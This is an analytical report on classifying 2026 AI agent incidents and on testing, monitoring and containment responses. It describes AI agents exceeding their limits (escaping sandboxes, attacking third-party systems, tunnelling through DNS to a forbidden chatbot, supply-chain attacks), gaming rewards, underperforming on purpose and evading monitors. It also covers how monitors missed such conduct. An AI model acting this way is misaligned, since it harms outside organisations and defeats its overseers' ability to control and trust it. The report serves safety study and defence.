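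In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the investigation at the end of September but did not say whether it had found any violation. The FTC has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The classification could matter because of the marketing. If a company advertised a model as trustworthy while knowing that it tended to ignore limits, an alignment failure would be stronger evidence that the company had deceived customers than a badly configured test environment would be.

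### Incentives behind labels

Calling a failure "operational" helps a company that sells the model, because customers can conclude that the model is sound and engineers only need to fix the test. Anthropic's verdict in July had this advantage for the company.

The term "rogue AI" can instead protect the company's managers, because it suggests that a machine escaped human control and draws attention away from the people who weakened its safeguards, let a test continue or waited a month to notify a victim. LASST's complaint emphasises such decisions. It alleges that OpenAI disabled safety filters and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. The group says in a blog post, quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, that developers can't avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it".

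A developer that calls a failure "misalignment" admits a fault in its model, which is damaging, but the term can also make the fault seem to belong to the whole industry. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI as saying that it does not believe "the AI industry has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company looks less culpable for a problem that nobody knows how to solve, but that doesn't excuse the decision to run the model without adequate monitoring.

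Governments and outside experts have interests too. The Australian prime minister's office announced that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" government websites, a description that leaves out the agency's outdated portal. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything about the break-in unless both sides agreed. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues persuasively that an organisation remains accountable for the actions its agents select. Recorded Future also sells security intelligence, so a diagnosis that leads executives to invest in monitoring suits its business.

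A speaker's incentive to choose a label does not make the label false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that the speaker did not select. The law can also change these incentives. Under California's rule, defendants in civil cases cannot use "the AI acted autonomously" as a defence. But a company that publicly calls its model reckless may help future claimants show that harm was foreseeable, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the diagnosis vague.

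### Blameless reviews and their limits

A blameless review separates investigation from punishment to encourage fuller answers. Investigators ask why each decision seemed sensible at the time, and the organisation promises not to discipline people for honest mistakes. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

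OpenAI's alert of 27 June shows why this can help. Staff who fear dismissal have little reason to explain why they let the hacking test continue. If they can speak freely, the company may learn that port scanning looked normal in such a test, and can then write a better rule. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI now requires responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Australia may offer companies a similar incentive to be open, since HeadTopics reports that those that disclose incidents promptly should receive some protection from penalties.

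The aviation scheme excludes deliberate violations and crimes, and a review of an AI incident should likewise not protect someone who knowingly exposed outsiders to serious danger. A review can also protect employees without protecting their employer. Hugging Face and the software maintainer whom AISI's agent targeted never agreed to give up a claim in exchange for better information. Investigators should still be willing to conclude that a model has a bad disposition, because the developer can use that finding to decide what to retrain, and it punishes nobody.

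A blameless review also needs some independence and openness for outsiders to trust it. Services Australia helped carry out Australia's rapid review, even though the review covered the government's own handling of the incident. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the review whether ministers waited nine days because staff followed a poor procedure or failed to follow a good one.

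## What each classification implies for testing and prevention

An explanation of a harmful incident can prevent the next one only if it leads to testable predictions. Each explanation implies a different result when the developer changes the setting, the barriers, the instructions or the model.

| If the harm came from | Will it recur in other settings? | Will it survive better isolation? | Will clearer instructions stop it? | Will stronger models do it more? |
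|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unwanted disposition (alignment failure) | Yes, under similar pressure | The attempts will, though fewer will succeed | Only for limits that somebody spells out | That depends on their training |
| A weak or missing barrier (containment failure) | Yes, wherever the same gap exists | No, once engineers close the gap | They do not change the barrier | Yes, because they find more gaps |
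| Too little skill or understanding (capability shortfall) | Yes, on tasks of similar difficulty | The errors will, though fewer will reach outsiders | Yes, if the agent lacked information | No, they should do it less |
| More ability than the designers assumed (underestimated capability) | Yes, wherever controls rest on the same estimate | Only if the designers underestimate the agent again | They do not change what the agent can do | Yes, until the estimates catch up |

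Most incidents have several causes, so real results will be mixed. Counting attempts is more informative than counting harm. Once engineers close a gap, harm through that gap stops whatever the agent's disposition, so a month without harm is weak evidence about the agent. If the agent keeps trying to get out, its disposition, or its misunderstanding of the task, has not changed.

### Testing how often an agent attempts harm

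To check for an alignment failure, developers need a propensity test. They put a model in many situations where crossing a limit would help it, and count how often it tries. The task should be impossible to complete within the limit, because an agent that can succeed legitimately has little reason to cross it. Testers can then vary only what the agent is told about permission. They might tell it nothing, put a notice on the target system, or directly order it not to proceed. An agent that stops when it sees the notice may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, but misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why an agent ignores a direct order. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it reran Opus 4.7's attack on a real company.

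Anthropic has since added three simulated scenarios to its standard pre-release tests. The first is a hacking exercise that can only be solved by going outside the stated scope. The second is software engineering, data and system administration work that an agent cannot finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The third imitates the Hugging Face attack, which none of the company's production models carried out.

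| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severe harm here means faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Anthropic measured it over 150 runs.

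Mythos 5 did badly in both scenarios, as one would expect if its disposition were not specific to hacking. But the results for other models show that behavior in one setting may be a poor guide to behavior in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary work, yet it did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of attempted escapes but a fairly low rate of severe harm. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have misjudged at least one model.

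The rates are probably higher than they would be in practice, because an AI auditor ran the scenarios and tried to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often real work creates the same conditions. In every harmful run, the model also appeared to treat something around it as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Since the scenarios were in fact simulated, it is hard to tell from these results whether the model would harm real people or had correctly recognised a test.

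A score of zero is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a model attempts nothing harmful in 150 runs. Its true rate could still be about 2%, because a model with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of getting through 150 runs without an attempt:

(1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, 10,000 agents would make about 200 attempts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July hacking test.

### Attacking the test environment first

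To prevent a containment failure, testers should look for gaps in the sandbox before an agent finds them. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to let the model attack the sandbox first. The model studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, ideally with the sandbox placed inside another one and no internet connection. People supervise the model closely, and it has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

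The company also asks testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. Confirming this partly addresses disposition, because unsolvable tasks are a common reason for agents to search outside their scope. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the agent has no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim would be false and would give the agent a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

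*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* draws a different precaution from each developer's incidents. The OpenAI case calls for testing shared services and testing agents that adapt as they search for a way out. The Anthropic case calls for checking whether the environment matches its description. The Google case calls for controls that reject unapproved credentials and verify a target's identity before the agent logs in.

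A test that tells a model to escape its sandbox measures whether it can escape, not whether it would do so unasked. If the model deliberately underperforms, the test will also make the sandbox look stronger than it is. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers explicitly told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. This result does not show that the model would do so without instructions.

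Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, would control only the boundary, with a checkpoint that inspects each proposed action and can block it. But he also recommends monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each step of an attack can look ordinary on its own. Such monitoring again requires judging the agent's behaviour.

### Measuring full ability without endangering outsiders

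A developer who has underestimated a model needs to measure its abilities better, but removing filters and adding realistic connections, as AISI did in July, makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

The conflict is partly avoidable because safeguards differ in what they block. Anthropic's ordinary hacking filters would have stopped all three of its main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), because the instructions described a hacking exercise. But with those filters on, nobody could measure hacking ability. A monitor that blocks only attempts to leave the test environment can stay on while the agent attacks its assigned target as hard as it can.

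Testers can also turn the internet off or simulate it. AISI did this for later tests, which made them somewhat less realistic. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted attack route. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

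AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The range had no human defenders, AISI had switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a faulty router let the models reach protected systems sooner than intended. Mathur quotes AISI in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". These weaknesses make the success less impressive, but AISI still expects the models can do more than it measured. The faulty router also shows why the range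 should be disconnected from the internet, so that a mistake in the range affects only the measurement.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures gave little warning of how its successor would perform, because a test that a model always fails cannot show how close the next model is to passing. Developers therefore also need tests with several levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels but left most medium and hard challenges unsolved, and that neither model solved any challenges at the top level.

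These measurements should determine how strong the next environment must be. OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a web browser's sandbox and, separately, gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. An environment that relies on either barrier alone is too weak for Astra. Since test results are a lower limit on a model's ability, engineers also need to make the environment stronger than those results require.

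### Why a hundredfold improvement is hard to interpret

In the largest reported improvement, OpenAI measured a hundredfold fall in infrastructure compromise under its product harness and instructions, compared with the brief, generic instructions it uses for research models.

The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI's report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. Since the company changed the harness and the instructions together, either could have done the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models compromise infrastructure in 20% of runs without either change and 0.2% with both. At least three explanations fit:

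| Explanation | Neither change | New instructions only | New harness only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions do all the work | 20% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| The harness does all the work | 20% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Each reduces the rate tenfold | 20% | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

A business that keeps the harness but writes its own instructions could therefore keep all the protection or lose all of it. OpenAI could find out which by testing the configurations in the two middle columns. Until then, the result is good evidence that the whole package helps in this exercise, but weak evidence about which parts anyone can safely change.

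It is also hard to tell from comparisons between models which remedy worked. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, but Anthropic had changed several parts of their training. The company's experiment with extra exercises on respecting limits comes closer to isolating the effect of one remedy.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Anthropic tested several monitors on recordings of its incidents. Its new live monitor, which blocks attempts to leave the sandbox before they run, caught the behaviour "reliably", though Anthropic gives no rate. The company designed this monitor for such behaviour after the incidents, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch something new.

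Other monitors gave less consistent results. Auto mode, a feature of the company's coding product, checks each potentially dangerous action and blocks some. An offline monitor later reads recordings that include the model's reasoning.

| Recording | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result of the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
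| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. But without the reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident, since the actions and results alone did not make the harm clear. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning could catch both cases, but it would also produce more false alarms.

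In a small number of reruns, after auto mode blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried a similar one by another route and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. A monitor that ends the whole run gives a persistent agent fewer chances than one that blocks single actions.

OpenAI has similar results from replays. Its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also replayed earlier misconduct inside the company, and reports that new safeguards caught considerably more of it than before and that every miss was of low severity. In one of those misses, a model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.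 Those attempts failed, but similar probing preceded the Hugging Face attack, so the "low severity" rating may reflect the outcome more than the seriousness of the behaviour.

Monitoring a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. Campus Technology reports that Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage in tests where researchers had told it to avoid detection. OpenAI says it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

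### Repairing the training

Developers who conclude that a disposition caused the harm have to look at what their training rewards. Anthropic was already doing this in February, when it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model, and changed the exercises.

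In April, it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Some were broken, and a model could cheat on others. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty exercises stayed in use longer than necessary.

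These repairs did not prevent the summer's incidents. Anthropic suspects they prevented worse ones. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody ran the same models without the repairs. Anthropic did deliberately train a model on faulty exercises, but that model is only indirect evidence for the claim.

### The incident of 20 September

If a developer repairs only the barrier, the model keeps its bad disposition and may next run on a customer's network that the developer does not control. Retraining only the model leaves a gap in the barrier that the next model, which may have different training, could exploit. Mistaking a bad disposition for a capability shortfall could be worse, because the developer might wait for a more capable model to fix the problem, and that model's attacks would succeed more often.

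A case at OpenAI soon tested both repairs. The company had strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades were insufficient. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web.

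Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes what followed. The search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried other search engines without success. It guessed that its task came from a known benchmark, found a stored copy of the benchmark and searched it for the answer. Then it tried to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct request, but the agent found a way to send the chatbot questions through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It tested this method successfully with a question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

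The behaviour resembles what happened in July, although this time nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. When its task was blocked, the agent again searched for the benchmark's answers and then turned to a forbidden connection. OpenAI had stopped training and running July's main research model and the models derived from it, so this was apparently a different model. We would expect an alignment failure to recur in a new setting like this, and the most likely source is something that OpenAI's training runs have in common.

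The case also fits a containment failure, because the agent needed the gap in the DNS controls. Underestimated capability is a weaker explanation, because the agent did not need a surprising new skill. Security engineers have long known that DNS can carry other data out of a closed network.

OpenAI said that its training reward "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but the penalty had not prevented it, perhaps because a penalty can discourage an action only after the agent has tried it. A company that relied on retraining alone would have had an agent online before the retraining took effect. OpenAI instead paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked its own system again.

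A later review found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring had underrated the severity of some of these cases. Some alerts marked an attempt as failed because the agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. This confuses whether the agent succeeded at its task with whether the isolation held.

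OpenAI then added two independent layers of blocking and said it would train a new model with extra alignment measures instead of continuing with the old one. This was sensible because the evidence pointed to both alignment and containment failure. But if the behaviour now disappears, OpenAI will not know from that alone whether the new model is better aligned or only better contained.

### GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1

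AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulation of July's unsanctioned attack on a software project. AISI switched off the filters against hacking, and no live system was at risk. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. Testers then watched for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use.

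Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures count only completed attacks, so they reflect both propensity and ability. If Astra and Sol had both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in about one attempt in five and Astra in nearly all of them. AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation. Separate figures for attempts and successes would show how much propensity and ability each contributed.

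AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so a misunderstanding about scope cannot easily explain all of its behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after writing that the reply was probably automated. The reply was ambiguous, since a person who says this may be delegating the decision. A better test would also include runs where the reply is a clear refusal and runs where no reply comes. An agent that attacks after a refusal has a much worse disposition than one that reads too much into a vague answer.

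OpenAI, by contrast, reports that in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by a company that sells software security, criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the less favourable independent findings, though OpenAI's more detailed system card included them. Both sets of results can be correct, since a model may behave better in office work and worse in a hacking exercise. Anthropic's two scenarios produced similar reversals.

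Greater ability does not by itself predict more misconduct. Astra behaved worse than its predecessor in AISI's simulation, but Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's. The alignment explanation predicts this pattern if the difference lies in training, although AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for future models. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI treated the model's tendency to exceed its scope as a reason not to release it, even though OpenAI's products have safeguards that the July tests lacked. The December tests of GPT-6.2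 Astra measured how well the model could hack a target it was authorised to attack, so they do not show whether OpenAI has fixed that tendency.

### Responding to cases that fit no single category

OpenAI's new procedure for misaligned behaviour defines its triggers by what the agent does. The listed triggers are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and evasion of a third party's security controls. Responders can therefore act without first deciding whether an incident is a security breach or an alignment failure. This would make it harder for staff to let a test continue after an alert, as they did in June.

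OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. A separate 30-minute limit for clearing the alert begins after that. The most severe alerts go to people who are on call day and night. The procedure also requires OpenAI to specify who can isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The September incident was an early test of these arrangements. A monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Staff were unsure whether the run should already have stopped. Detection had improved greatly since July, but OpenAI still needed a working shutdown and clear instructions in case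 it failed.

Anthropic relies less on a person's decision. When its live monitor detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is faster, though false alarms will end some legitimate tests. In training, the company uses a modified version of the monitor, designed to avoid rewarding models for evading it. Outside testers must also have a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise, and must end any run that goes beyond that scope.

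Both companies and AISI now also search old recordings. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time of iTnews' report. Such searches can find incidents that nobody recognised when they happened, but a reviewing model may miss the same cases as a live monitor if it wrongly accepts another model's justification for its actions.

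OpenAI has begun a review that it expects to take several months, and has notified dozens of outside organisations whose controls its agents bypassed or whose systems they otherwise affected. According to Mediafax, the incidents included agents using exposed passwords and getting round subscription barriers. Some of these cases would hardly count as security breaches under an ordinary procedure, but the organisations can now check their systems and decide how serious the intrusion was.
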